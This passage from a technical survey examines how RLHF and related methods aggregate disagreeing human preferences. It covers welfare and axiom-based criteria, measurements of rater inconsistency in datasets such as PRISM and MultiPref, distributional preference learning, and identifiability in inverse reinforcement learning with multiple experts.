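These are worst cases for a single question, and they assume that training reaches the equilibrium. Nash learning can still choose badly when people are very consistent. In the 60/40 population, where everyone always picks the answer they prefer, it returns X, which gives people less than a sixth of the average utility they would get from Y. If the same people chose by the Bradley-Terry rule, Y would win most comparisons and Nash learning would return it. The pool of answers can also matter. Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies of an answer can disturb the equilibrium, however close they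 are, although exact copies do not.

### Judging by axioms instead of averages

Distortion assumes that one person's utility can be compared with another's. Voting theorists often avoid such comparisons and judge a method by axioms, which are conditions that refer only to who prefers what. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* applies two of them to reward learning. Pareto optimality requires the reward model to rank one answer above another if everyone prefers it. Pairwise majority consistency applies when the majority verdicts on all pairs form a single ranking that the reward model can express, and it requires the model to produce that ranking.

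The Borda count satisfies Pareto optimality, which requires respecting every unanimous preference, but not majority consistency. A reward model that is linear in fixed features can fail both, and the paper proves this for a wide class of convex losses as well as for Bradley-Terry fitting. Fitting to majority verdicts instead of individual votes guarantees majority consistency, but no linear method that uses only the winner of each majority contest can guarantee Pareto optimality. The paper therefore constructs a voting rule that meets both conditions, called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. From the Pareto-optimal rankings that a linear reward can express, the rule selects one that places answers with many majority wins as high as possible.

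That rule is a search over rankings and doesn't resemble ordinary training. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, ask whether training by loss minimisation can be saved. They first show why it fails, with a single rater and three answers described by two features:

| Answer | Features | Rater's value | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 1 |
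| b | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| c | (−0.01, 0.01) | 0.005 | about −0.01 |

In one instance of the construction, the rater gives the first feature a weight of 0.5 and the second a weight of 1, and so slightly prefers c to b. Suppose the reward model's weight vector must have length 1. Two of the three comparisons involve a, which is far from b and c along the first feature, so fitting them well requires putting nearly all of the weight on that feature. The learned reward then ranks b above c.

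With several raters, disagreement itself limits the length of the weight vector. When raters disagree along some direction, a large weight in that direction contradicts one side and incurs a heavy penalty. Disagreement about other answers therefore leaves too little weight for a comparison on which all the raters agree.

More flexible reward models don't remove the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that both axioms can fail for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, and that Pareto optimality can fail for small neural networks with one hidden layer and bounded weights. Changing the data works better. If the differences between compared answers point in all directions equally often and have equal length, a linear reward satisfies Pareto optimality under suitable assumptions, even for answers that never appeared in training, though majority consistency can still fail. *Axiom Satisfiability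 of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents a practical algorithm that violates both axioms less often than linear Bradley-Terry fitting on synthetic and real preferences.

Unanimity among thousands of raters is rare, so the first axiom, Pareto optimality, may seldom apply to them. Hollender and Kraiczy have in mind models trained on comparisons made under a few written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, as some developers do. Each principle can count as a voter, and a failure of Pareto optimality would then mean rewarding an answer over another that is more helpful, more honest and less harmful.

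### Protecting the worst-off group

A method can satisfy both axioms and achieve high average utility while still ignoring a minority on every question. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proposes maximising the utility of the worst-off group instead.

They begin with an impossibility result. Suppose a group makes up a share η of the population, and let ε measure how much further its preferences lie from those of some reference group than any other group's preferences do. If ε is positive, a policy trained on pooled comparisons falls short of the best policy for the group by at least a constant times

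ε · (1 − η).

Small groups with unusual preferences therefore have the largest guaranteed shortfall. But each group's shortfall is measured against a policy made for that group alone. Whenever two groups have different ideal policies, any single policy must fall short for at least one of them, including the policy that Chakraborty and colleagues recommend. So their theorem rules out serving everyone perfectly with pooled training, but it doesn't determine how to divide the shortfall among groups.

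Their experiment makes a stronger case because the groups had compatible wishes. They used film reviews to simulate a majority who wanted positive text and didn't care about length, and a minority who wanted short text and didn't care about tone. Short, positive reviews could have pleased both groups, but ordinary RLHF produced very positive text and ignored length.

Chakraborty and colleagues' remedy starts with an expectation-maximisation algorithm that alternates between estimating which group produced which feedback and refitting a separate reward model for each group. They then train the policy to maximise the lowest of the groups' scores. They report that this improved on existing methods for two language models, GPT-2 and Tulu2-7B.

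Comparisons do not determine the zero point of each person's utility, which is why Shirali and colleagues rule out the minimum as a welfare function. The 60/40 population shows how the policy that maximises the minimum depends on that zero point. Suppose the system answers X with probability p. If we measure utility from each person's less preferred answer, the majority get p and the minority get 10(1 − p). The minimum is highest when these are equal, at p = 10/11, so protecting the worst-off means giving the majority their preferred answer 91% of the time, even though they have less at stake. If we measure from a coin toss between the two answers, the majority get p − 0.5 and the minority get 5 − 10p, and the minimum is highest at p = 0.5. On either scale, average utility is highest when the system always answers Y.

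### Welfare floors

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, use the coin toss as their zero point throughout. They assume that each person's utility is linear in fixed features, with weights θₙ for person n, and that the system, with weights θ, chooses between two options at a time. Let α be the difference in features between the two options. The system's impact is then

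ψ(θ) = E[ α · ( σ(α·θ) − ½ ) ],

averaged over the choices it will face in use. Person n's gain over a coin toss is simply θₙ · ψ(θ).

A person's welfare is a complicated function of the system's weights but a linear function of its impact. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the achievable impacts form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces, and that each impact in its interior corresponds to exactly one set of weights, apart from changes to the weights that never affect a choice. Maximising average welfare is therefore a linear optimisation problem, even with a floor such as the rule that nobody may end up worse off than under a coin toss. With a floor, the solution is an ordinary weighted average that gives extra weight to the people the floor protects. Maximising the minimum welfare is the special case in which the planner raises a common floor as high as possible.

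By the same mathematics, a system trained with pooled RLHF has the same impact as one that picks a labeller at random for each question and copies that person's choice, provided the training questions match those in use. When labellers make no mistakes and all label equally often, this is a random dictatorship, a rule that gives people no reason to misreport their preferences but has unbounded distortion. The worst case is again a small group with very strong preferences opposed by a nearly indifferent majority.

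Wojtowicz and colleagues then estimated individual preferences in four datasets of human choices, on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. The chatbot data came from 2,387 annotators in the Community Alignment dataset, with each answer reduced to 15 features. Average-welfare maximisation, pooled RLHF and random dictatorship all left some of these annotators worse off than a coin toss. A welfare floor removed those harms by construction but lowered average welfare, and higher floors lowered it more. A small number of annotators accounted for the loss.

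Random dictatorship lost only a limited share of the best average in all four datasets, so the unbounded loss did not appear. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed about which way each feature should count but differed on how much. In the trolley and chatbot data, they disagreed about direction, but without the lopsided pattern that the worst case depends on. These results are calculated from fitted preferences, so their accuracy is limited by the quality of the features. The calculations also require knowing who made each choice.

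### Two labels from the same person

Most preference datasets discard or never use information about which rater made each judgment, though even a little of it is valuable. Without it, a single rater who picks X over Y 60% of the time produces the same data as a population in which 60% of people always pick X and the rest always pick Y. If each person judges the pair twice, the single rater picks X both times in 36% of cases, assuming independent choices, whereas 60% of people in the divided population pick X both times.

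Shirali and colleagues turn this into a correction for DPO. Let Δ be a person's reward gap between two answers, and m its average over people. Standard DPO treats the overall win rate as σ(m). A better approximation adds a term for disagreement:

win rate ≈ σ(m) + ½ σ″(m) · Var(Δ).

No standard estimator can recover the variance of people's reward gaps from anonymous data. If the data includes pairs of labels from the same person, a model can learn how often one person would choose a given option both times if asked the same question twice. Subtracting the square of the option's win rate from that frequency gives the variance of people's choice probabilities, and dividing the result by σ′(m)² gives the approximate variance of their reward gaps. Nobody has to answer the same question twice, because the model generalises from pairs of different questions.

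If half the people prefer X by 2 and half prefer Y by 1, the average gap is 0.5 in favour of X. X wins 57.5% of comparisons, and the uncorrected formula converts that rate into a gap of 0.30. The corrected formula gives 0.51.

The correction is less reliable when disagreement is large. In the earlier population, where 70% prefer X by 1.79 and 30% prefer Y by 10, Y is better on average. Training that starts from indifference and applies the correction at its standard strength would settle on a gap of about 0.85 in favour of X, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected gap of 0.41. Shirali and colleagues simulated a milder case with three types of user whose favourite answers lay at different points on a circle. DPO favoured the middle type's answers. The corrected version favoured those of the two outer types, as the best policy does, and came closer to that policy when the researchers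 strengthened the correction.

Halpern and colleagues describe results under the stronger assumption that rewards are linear in known features. Two comparisons per person are then enough to identify the whole distribution of preferences, so a developer could optimise any welfare function, although the usual problem of setting zero points remains. Asking people to pick the best of three answers can also identify preferences under suitable conditions, and the time people take to decide gives some indication of how much they care.

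Gölz and colleagues prove that, even with two or more comparisons per person, no method can beat the bound D if it rarely chooses a Condorcet loser, an answer that loses to each alternative by majority vote. In their example, a small shift in utilities turns answer a, the best on average, into a Condorcet loser. A method that chooses a must then go against the majority in every comparison with another answer, which many voting theorists would count as a defect.

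### Labels from every type of user

Shirali and colleagues show that a developer can recover the average reward exactly if they can divide people into equally common types and have a member of each type label every pair of answers. In the Bradley-Terry model, the odds that one type picks X over Y are e^Δ, where Δ is the gap between that type's rewards for X and Y. If the types choose independently, the odds that all of them pick X rather than all picking Y are the product of these odds, which is e raised to the sum of the gaps.

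In the population where half prefer X by 2 and half prefer Y by 1, both types pick X in 23.7% of cases and both pick Y in 8.7%. The ratio of these percentages is 2.72, or e¹, so the gaps in favor of X (2 and −1) sum to 1 and average 0.5. A version of the DPO loss applied only to unanimous cases therefore learns the best policy for average reward.

It has to throw away the other 68% of the labels in this example. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any loss that trains the policy directly, depends on the answers only through the policy's probabilities, and converges to the right result must ignore every case in which the types disagree. Unanimous cases are also rarest where disagreement matters most. Two types with opposite preferences of 5 units agree about 1.3% of the time, and only when one of them makes a mistake. If people never made mistakes, opposed types would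 never agree and the method would learn nothing about the pairs they dispute.

In the earlier experiment with Llama-3-8B, training on unanimous labels raised agreement with the true average reward by 4.3 percentage points, to 93.9% for reward models and 71.7% for DPO. For each pair, the researchers repeatedly simulated the three types' choices until all three agreed. The comparison therefore excludes the cost of the discarded labels, which would be considerable with human raters.

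### A separate reward model for each type

The waste comes from training the policy directly. Shirali and colleagues suggest fitting one reward model per type, averaging the models' scores, and using the average to relabel the comparisons. The relabelled data behave as if they came from a single rater whose rewards are the population's average, so DPO or any similar method can use them. This approach uses every label, and the resulting policy converges to the right one if each type's reward model converges to that type's true rewards.

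This restores the single-rater guarantee for average reward, but it requires training and storing several models. The developer must also know or be able to infer each rater's type, and people within a type must share a reward function. If they don't, the original problem recurs within each type on a smaller scale. Methods that infer types from the comparisons, such as MaxMin-RLHF, avoid asking raters about themselves, but Shirali and colleagues point out that this requires additional assumptions.

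## How much of the disagreement among real raters is systematic?

Training separate reward models and collecting labels from every type of user are worthwhile only if raters differ in stable ways. The rate at which raters agree with each other cannot show whether they do, because two careless people disagree as easily as two people with opposite tastes. We also need to measure how often each rater gives the same answer when shown the same item again.

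Let p be the probability that a given person picks X over Y, which may vary from person to person. If choices are independent, then

P(one person gives the same verdict twice) − P(two people agree) = 2 · Var(p),

where Var(p) is the variance of p across people. In the earlier 60/40 example, two people agree 52% of the time whether everyone is equally inconsistent or the population is divided. In the first case people also repeat their own verdicts 52% of the time, so all the disagreement is noise. In the second they repeat them every time.

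### Agreement between raters

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined the individual labels behind two datasets whose creators had released only combined labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of chatbot answers with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. The researchers counted a pair as diverging if raters favoured different answers and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. Raters on both sides had strong preferences in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

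Agreement varies a good deal with the task. *TaP* (2025), a paper on a method for generating preference data, reports that human annotators agreed on nearly 80% of 300 sampled prompts, and compares this with a range of 60% to 75%.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues also looked for the causes of disagreement by reading diverging pairs. They drew up a list of ten causes, and a pair could have several:

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
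|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

They conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste rather than raters' mistakes. This is plausible, but they inferred the causes from the answers being compared. If one answer is much longer than the other, raters may well have disagreed about length, but nobody in these datasets labelled the same pair twice, so we don't know whether the person who chose the short answer would choose it again.

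### The same person, asked twice

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot answers three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same answer in 68% of cases overall, in 74% where they had first called one answer much better, and in 59% where they had called it slightly better.

Leaving ties aside, people who pick their own favourite 80% of the time would give the same answer to a repeated question 68% of the time, and two such people with identical tastes would agree just as often. The disagreement in preference datasets, where agreement is typically around 70%, could therefore come entirely from raters' inconsistency, though ten people are too few to show that it does.

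People also seem to be least consistent on the questions that divide them. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) reports a study in which 52 people answered at least 300 questions about moral choices, with six scenarios repeated. Across all the repeated scenarios, most people gave the same response more than 90% of the time, but only five always did. Responses were significantly less stable on the controversial scenarios than on the uncontroversial ones, with individual stability on the controversial ones ranging from 50% to 100%. Some of the disagreement on contested questions therefore comes from individuals changing their own answers.

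Larger datasets contain accidental repeats. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and scored the answers from 1 to 100. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues searched PRISM for pairs of nearly identical exchanges scored by the same person. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of the 683 pairs (20%).

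The researchers then read the 44 inconsistent cases in which the exchanges were identical, and judged that in 25 of them the rater had no real attitude to report. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In another 14, the rater seemed to have formed a preference on the spot. For example, one person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54. Four cases looked like misread tasks, and one looked like a real but unsettled opinion. Because the researchers selected these cases for being inconsistent, the cases show what instability looks like but not how common it is.

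Wording also affects ratings. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100, Ghafouri and colleagues found 281 cases in which one person rated two prompts with equivalent meanings. The two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17% of these cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rephrased version.

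This instability did not average out across raters. The less consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower than the more consistent half, and removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of the rating gap may come from the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything at 100 has little room for inconsistency. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency, so a developer could not easily screen for inconsistent raters in advance.

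Selecting disputed items can make disagreement look less stable than it is, because such a sample contains an unusual number of scoring mistakes. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators rescored 250 texts for subjectivity, many of them chosen because the first scores were far apart. The annotators' second scores had a correlation of 0.68 with each other, which was higher than either annotator's correlation with their own first scores. This may reflect how the texts were chosen rather than the lack of a stable difference between the annotators.

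Repeating questions cannot detect a stable misunderstanding. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative", and who would pass every consistency check. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a benchmark of what people want robots to do, treats differences between participants as genuine preferences. It gives more weight to participants who repeat their own choices, so a participant who consistently misread the question would get full weight.

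### Splitting disagreement into its sources

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) uses a statistical model to divide disagreement among several sources at once. The data came from four annotators who judged whether one sentence follows from another in 500 sentence pairs and explained their labels. Two months later, they judged all the labels and explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written them.

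A typical label had about a 90% chance of acceptance. From the variances that Chew and colleagues report, we can work out how much each source contributed to the variation that their model could attribute:

| Source | Share |
|---|---|
| How strict the judge was in general | 49% |
| How hard the item was | 40% |
| Whether a particular judge tended to accept a particular labeller's work | 10% |
| Who wrote the label | 1% |

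Chew and colleagues conclude that stable personal differences describe this task better than a single truth plus error. The implications for reward models are less clear. General strictness doesn't matter when raters compare two answers, because someone who marks every answer down by the same amount still ranks them in the same order. The pairwise pattern is closer to a difference of viewpoint, but it accounts for only a tenth of the total. The researchers point out that even this pattern could arise because two people use the same shortcut or learned from the same guidelines.

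Better evidence of stable disagreement comes from the ambiguous items. Annotators were more likely to depart from the consensus on these items, partly because the researchers used the pattern of labels to identify ambiguity. But the odds that annotators later rejected their own label were about a third lower on ambiguous items than on others, so they were standing by readings that their colleagues did not share. With only four annotators and one task, these estimates are weak evidence about raters in general.

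### Differences between people and groups

PRISM links every rating to a participant's profile, so researchers can compare groups. Kirk and colleagues ranked the 21 models by how often people preferred them. Mistral-7B ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall, and Llama-7B ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia. However, random samples of 100 participants also produced quite different rankings, so some of these shifts may be due to chance.

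Participants also chose their own topics, so a group might favour a model because it handles that group's questions well. To reduce this problem, Kirk and colleagues looked at clusters of people who had asked the same thing, such as seven religious and seven irreligious people who asked whether God exists. People still preferred different answers, though such clusters are small. In the American sample, no model had more than a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite when it appeared with three randomly chosen others.

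Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, avoided the problem of topics by giving people the same prompts and answers. They surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, each of whom saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts and chose among four answers to each. For most prompts, three of the answers represented the two ends and the middle of a value dimension, either traditional versus secular values or security versus self-expression. In all five countries, people's average positions varied widely on both dimensions. Each person's positions depend on at most about 14 choices, so some of the spread is chance, but it is hard to attribute all of it to carelessness.

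The same study suggests that ordinary datasets understate disagreement about values, because raters can't reveal a preference for an answer they never see. When the researchers drew four answers from the same language model, 60% to 80% of the sets had no answer that expressed traditional values or none that emphasised security. Asking a model to write four answers that represent diverse values raised the share of sets with a traditional answer from 15% to 60%, on average across models.

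### Detecting disagreement from the spread of values

Distributional preference learning (DPL), which Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced in 2023, tries to detect disagreement without knowing who the raters are. Instead of a single value, the mean-and-variance version of DPL assigns each answer a normal distribution, with mean μ(a) and standard deviation σ(a). When a rater prefers a to b, the loss is

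−log Φ( ( μ(a) − μ(b) ) / √( σ(a)² + σ(b)² ) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The expression inside the logarithm is the probability that a value drawn for a exceeds one drawn for b.

The model can learn the spreads because a divisive answer wins or loses comparisons less lopsidedly than its average value would suggest. Suppose a's average value is 1 higher than b's. If both answers have a standard deviation of 0.5, a wins 92% of comparisons. If b's is 2 instead, a wins only 69%.

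To summarise a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues calculate

r² = Var[ μ(a) ] / ( Var[ μ(a) ] + E[ σ(a)² ] ),

where the variance and the average are taken over answers. This is the share of the variation in value that the answers themselves explain. The rest comes from hidden context, which includes raters' random errors as well as stable differences between them. A dataset of very similar answers will also tend to have a low r², because their average values differ little.

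The researchers tested DPL on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness labels, where they knew the hidden context. Two versions of DPL both gave a lower r² when the data mixed the two standards. The mean-and-variance version gave 0.89 on the helpfulness labels, 0.77 on the harmlessness labels and 0.53 on the two combined. The other version, which spreads probability over a fixed set of values, gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41.

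DPL also lets a developer score answers more cautiously, by using a low quantile instead of the average, such as the value that an answer has only a 1% chance of falling below. This penalises answers that are very good by one standard and very bad by another. On the jailbreak prompts described earlier, the fixed-values version of DPL with the 1% quantile preferred the harmful response in 13% of cases, compared with 25% for the ordinary reward model, and its accuracy at judging helpfulness did not fall. The gain came from the quantile, since the same model preferred the harmful response in 32% of cases when it used averages. Switching from averages to the quantile helped the mean-and-variance version less, lowering its rate from 31% to 20%.

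These were 2023 models, and a dataset that combines two sets of instructions is an easier test than ordinary disagreement. Zhang, Wang and colleagues later tried DPL's mean-and-variance version on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, using Llama-3-8B. They measured how well it could tell pairs that strongly divided raters from pairs on which raters agreed, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.55 and 0.57, slightly better than ordinary Bradley-Terry models, which scored between 0.44 and 0.49. It was worse at predicting which answer raters preferred, with accuracies of 53% and 57%, compared with 65% and 68% for a Bradley-Terry model trained on the same individual labels.

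The original loss ignores ties and the strength of preferences, and it treats the values of two answers as independent even when the answers are similar. Zhang, Wang and colleagues changed all three. Their version matched the accuracy of ordinary reward models and scored 0.62 and 0.58 at detecting division. A model trained on the individual 1-to-5 scores in HelpSteer2 reached 0.65, which is still too low to classify single pairs reliably but may be high enough to find the most divisive prompts. They used this model to rank the prompts in WildBench, a benchmark in which a language model grades answers. They read the 50 prompts with the highest predicted division and found that 21 raised a dispute over whether to comply or refuse, and 8 were underspecified.

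### The data needed to find groups

Even a perfect version of DPL could not find groups of raters in anonymous comparisons, because one inconsistent rater and a divided population can produce the same data, as the 60/40 example showed. Recording names would not help if each person supplied only one label, since one choice isn't enough to tell whether a person is consistent.

A second label from each person measures the stability of their answers if it repeats the same question, and shows which preferences go together if it answers a different one. Suppose two questions each have a blunt answer and a tactful one, and half of all choices on each question favour the blunt answer. If everyone answers at random, 25% of people will choose the blunt answer twice. If there are two consistent camps, 50% will. But people with firm tastes that are unrelated across the two questions would also produce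 25%, so their answers would look the same as random ones. Repeating one of the questions would distinguish the two groups, because people with firm tastes would give the same answer again, while random choosers would do so only half the time.

Public datasets differ in how much of this they record:

| Data | What they can separate | What they leave mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's labels: one rater per prompt, no rater identities | Nothing about raters | Every source of disagreement |
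| MultiPref and HelpSteer2: three to five raters per pair | Disputed pairs from undisputed ones | Inconsistency and stable taste |
| PRISM: a median of 19 comparisons per person, on prompts they chose | One person's tendencies from another's | Taste and choice of topic |
| Community Alignment: at least 10 raters on each of 2,582 prompts, and a median of 67 comparisons per person | Camps that recur across prompts | A slip and an isolated taste |
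| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*: the same person and pair, three days apart | Inconsistency from stable choice | Stable taste and stable error |

Zhang, Milli and colleagues collected the Community Alignment data, which contain 233,319 comparisons, after finding that ordinary candidate answers were too similar. By contrast, *MixDPO* (2026), which proposes a training method for varied preferences, uses Anthropic's labels as a relatively homogeneous control case, partly because differences between annotators are harder to observe in them. Those annotators may have disagreed just as much without the records showing it.

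Telling a stable error from a stable value requires some evidence of why people chose as they did. Annotators explained their choices in writing for 44% of the Community Alignment comparisons.

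## Can values be inferred from the behaviour of people who want different things?

People's actions, like their ratings, are evidence of what they want. A record of a driver's routes over a month, for example, contains many choices by one person and can be collected without asking anyone to fill in a form. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of recovering a reward function from such a record. Its main theorems give conditions under which the record determines the reward. Even the theorems that involve several people mostly assume that those people all want the same thing.

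In the usual model, a person (the expert or demonstrator) is in some state s, such as a location, and takes an action a, which leads to a new state s′ with known probabilities. The person receives a reward r(s, a) at each step. A reward one step later counts for γ times as much, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, identified the basic difficulty, which they called degeneracy. Any given behaviour is optimal under many reward functions. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, makes all behaviour optimal. They suggested choosing the reward that separates the observed behaviour most sharply from the alternatives. Later algorithms choose by other principles, as *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, but the choice always depends on something other than the data.

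### What one person's behaviour leaves open

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe this freedom exactly for people who choose better actions more often but not always. Let v(s) be the value of being in state s, meaning the discounted reward the person can expect from there on, plus a bonus for varied choices. The total value of an action is then

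Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[ v(s′) ],

and the person takes action a with probability

π(a | s) = exp( ( Q(s, a) − v(s) ) / λ ).

The number λ, called the temperature, sets how random the choices are. With two actions, a single state and λ = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry model. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[ v(s′) ].

If we watch for long enough, we learn π and the probabilities of moving between states, but we never observe v. Cao and colleagues prove that whatever function we substitute for v, the formula gives a reward that produces exactly the observed behaviour. With 100 states and 4 actions, there are 400 rewards to find. The action probabilities in each state sum to 1, so the behaviour supplies only 300 independent numbers, and 100 remain free, one for each state.

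Suppose a woman walks to a café every morning. She may enjoy the walk, or she may want the coffee. Changing v moves reward between the journey and the destination without changing her behaviour.

### A second person with the same values

If the café moved next door, a person who wanted coffee would still go, but a person who enjoyed the walk might not. A different discount factor can also distinguish these motives, because a short-sighted person gives less weight to the coffee at the end.

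Cao and colleagues therefore consider two experts who share a reward function but differ in their environments or discount factors. The formula must give the same reward for both:

λ log π₁(a | s) + v₁(s) − γ₁ E₁[ v₁(s′) ] = λ log π₂(a | s) + v₂(s) − γ₂ E₂[ v₂(s′) ].

The reward has dropped out, leaving one linear equation for each state-action pair. With |S| states, the unknowns are the 2|S| values of v₁ and v₂. Once we know them, the earlier formula gives the reward.

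Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a condition that is easy to check. For each action a, write the matrix block

[ I − γ₁T₁ₐ , I − γ₂T₂ₐ ],

where I is the identity matrix and Tᵢₐ holds the probabilities of moving between states when expert i takes action a. Stack the blocks for all the actions. The behaviour of the two experts determines the reward up to a constant if and only if the stacked matrix has rank 2|S| − 1. The rank is the number of independent equations, and the one that is missing corresponds to the constant, which never affects behaviour.

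The condition often holds. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 pairs of random environments with 18 states and 5 actions, and the rank was the required 35 for every pair. In a simulated grid of 100 squares, the condition held when the experts differed in either how reliably they moved or how much they discounted the future.

The reward cannot be recovered from experts' behaviour if part of the state changes regardless of what anybody does. For example, adding a bonus for sunny days to the reward changes nobody's behaviour, so observing more experts cannot show whether they like the sun. This need not matter in practice. In a grid with wind, Rolland and colleagues could not recover the reward from four experts who faced different wind patterns, but the reward they fitted still led to optimal behaviour under a new pattern. It could matter if a system later gained control over something that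 the experts could not affect.

### Two people with different values

If the experts have different rewards, r₁ and r₂, the two sides of the equation above no longer have to be equal. Each expert's behaviour leaves |S| numbers undetermined, and observing the other expert doesn't help determine them. We can still recover both reward functions by observing each expert in two sufficiently different environments, so the guarantee still holds for each expert separately. This requires more data, and we have to know which expert took each action.

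An analyst who wrongly assumes a shared reward will sometimes find out. Under the rank condition, Cao and colleagues' theorem leaves two possibilities: either no reward fits both experts, or exactly one does, up to a constant. If none fits, the assumption must be wrong somewhere. But one may fit even though the experts want different things. From the formula for r, we can work out that this happens whenever there are functions w₁ and w₂ for which

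r₂(s, a) − r₁(s, a) = ( w₁(s) − γ₁ E₁[ w₁(s′) ] ) − ( w₂(s) − γ₂ E₂[ w₂(s′) ] ).

The fitted reward then reproduces both people's behaviour perfectly and is wrong for at least one of them.

For example, suppose two people decide every day whether to exercise or rest. The first prefers exercise by 1 unit, and the second prefers rest by 1 unit. Neither is affected by what they did the day before. The first has a discount factor of 0.9, and the second thinks only about today, which is a discount factor of 0. With λ = 1, the first exercises on 73% of days and the second on 27%.

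If the state is what the person did yesterday, there are two states, and the matrix has rank 3, so the theorem's condition holds. The one shared reward that fits makes exercise 1 unit worse than rest on the day itself, but the day after exercise 2.22 units better. Under this reward, neither person likes exercise. The first seems to do it for the sake of tomorrow, and the second seems too short-sighted to do it. A system that used this reward to plan for the second person's long-term good would make them exercise, since 0.9 × 2.22 − 1 ≈ 1, even though they actually just prefer to rest.

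Such a mistake is easier to detect when the number of equations exceeds their rank by a wide margin. This example has four equations of rank 3, which leaves one check: the difference between the two people's log-odds of exercising must be the same after a day of exercise as after a day of rest. If only one of them liked to alternate, the check would fail and the analyst would know that no shared reward fits. With two actions, there is only one check, however many states there are. The grid with 100 squares and 4 actions has 400 equations of rank 199, which leaves 201 checks, so an accidental fit is much less likely.

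Observing more people also helps. A third person with a discount factor of 0.5 would fit the shared reward only if they preferred exercise by 0.11 units.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern when the experts did share a reward but the analyst didn't know their discount factors. In a small simulated task with two experts, for every pair of discount factors tested, some reward reproduced both experts' behaviour. About 40% of these rewards worked badly in new tasks. With three experts, only the true discount factors fitted the behaviour, in this task and in two others.

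These checks assume that we know each person's behaviour exactly. With real data the equations never hold exactly, so the analyst has to decide how much of the misfit to attribute to chance. Cao and colleagues also point out that if the equations are close to losing rank, small errors in the estimated behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward.

### Pooling everyone's choices

The analyst has even less to go on if the records don't show who did what. Suppose that three people repeatedly face the same choice between two actions in a single state, and that nobody acts for show to influence the result. Two of them prefer action 1 by 1.5 units and the third prefers action 2 by 4 units, all with λ = 1. The first two choose action 1 in 81.8% of cases and the third in 1.8%, so its share of all choices is

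( 81.8% + 81.8% + 1.8% ) / 3 = 55.1%.

If 55.1% of the demonstrators' pooled choices are for action 1, an algorithm that assumes a single demonstrator infers that action 1 is better by ln(0.551/0.449), or about 0.20 units. But two of the three demonstrators prefer action 1 by 1.5 units and the third prefers action 2 by 4 units, so action 2 is better on average by (4 − 1.5 − 1.5)/3, or about 0.33 units. Reward models fitted to anonymous comparisons make the same error.

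If everyone is in the same environment, a single reward won't necessarily fit their behaviour poorly when their goals differ. Cao and colleagues' first theorem shows that any set of action frequencies fits some reward exactly, as long as people sometimes take every action. This includes frequencies averaged over people with opposite goals.

When there are several states, pooling people's behaviour introduces another distortion, because each person's weight in the data for a state is proportional to how often they visit it. If people who dislike a park rarely go there, most of the actions recorded in the park come from people who like it.

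Like repeated labels from one rater, sequences of choices can reveal differences between people that the pooled average hides. A single demonstrator who chose action 1 in 55.1% of cases would choose it twice in a row about 30% of the time, compared with about 45% for a randomly chosen member of the population of three. The analyst can detect this without names, provided that each sequence comes from one person.

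### Different skill or different goals?

Some IRL methods are designed for varied demonstrators but treat the variation as a difference in skill. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026), for example, studies learning from "heterogeneous demonstrators", who share the same optimal behaviour and differ only in expertise.

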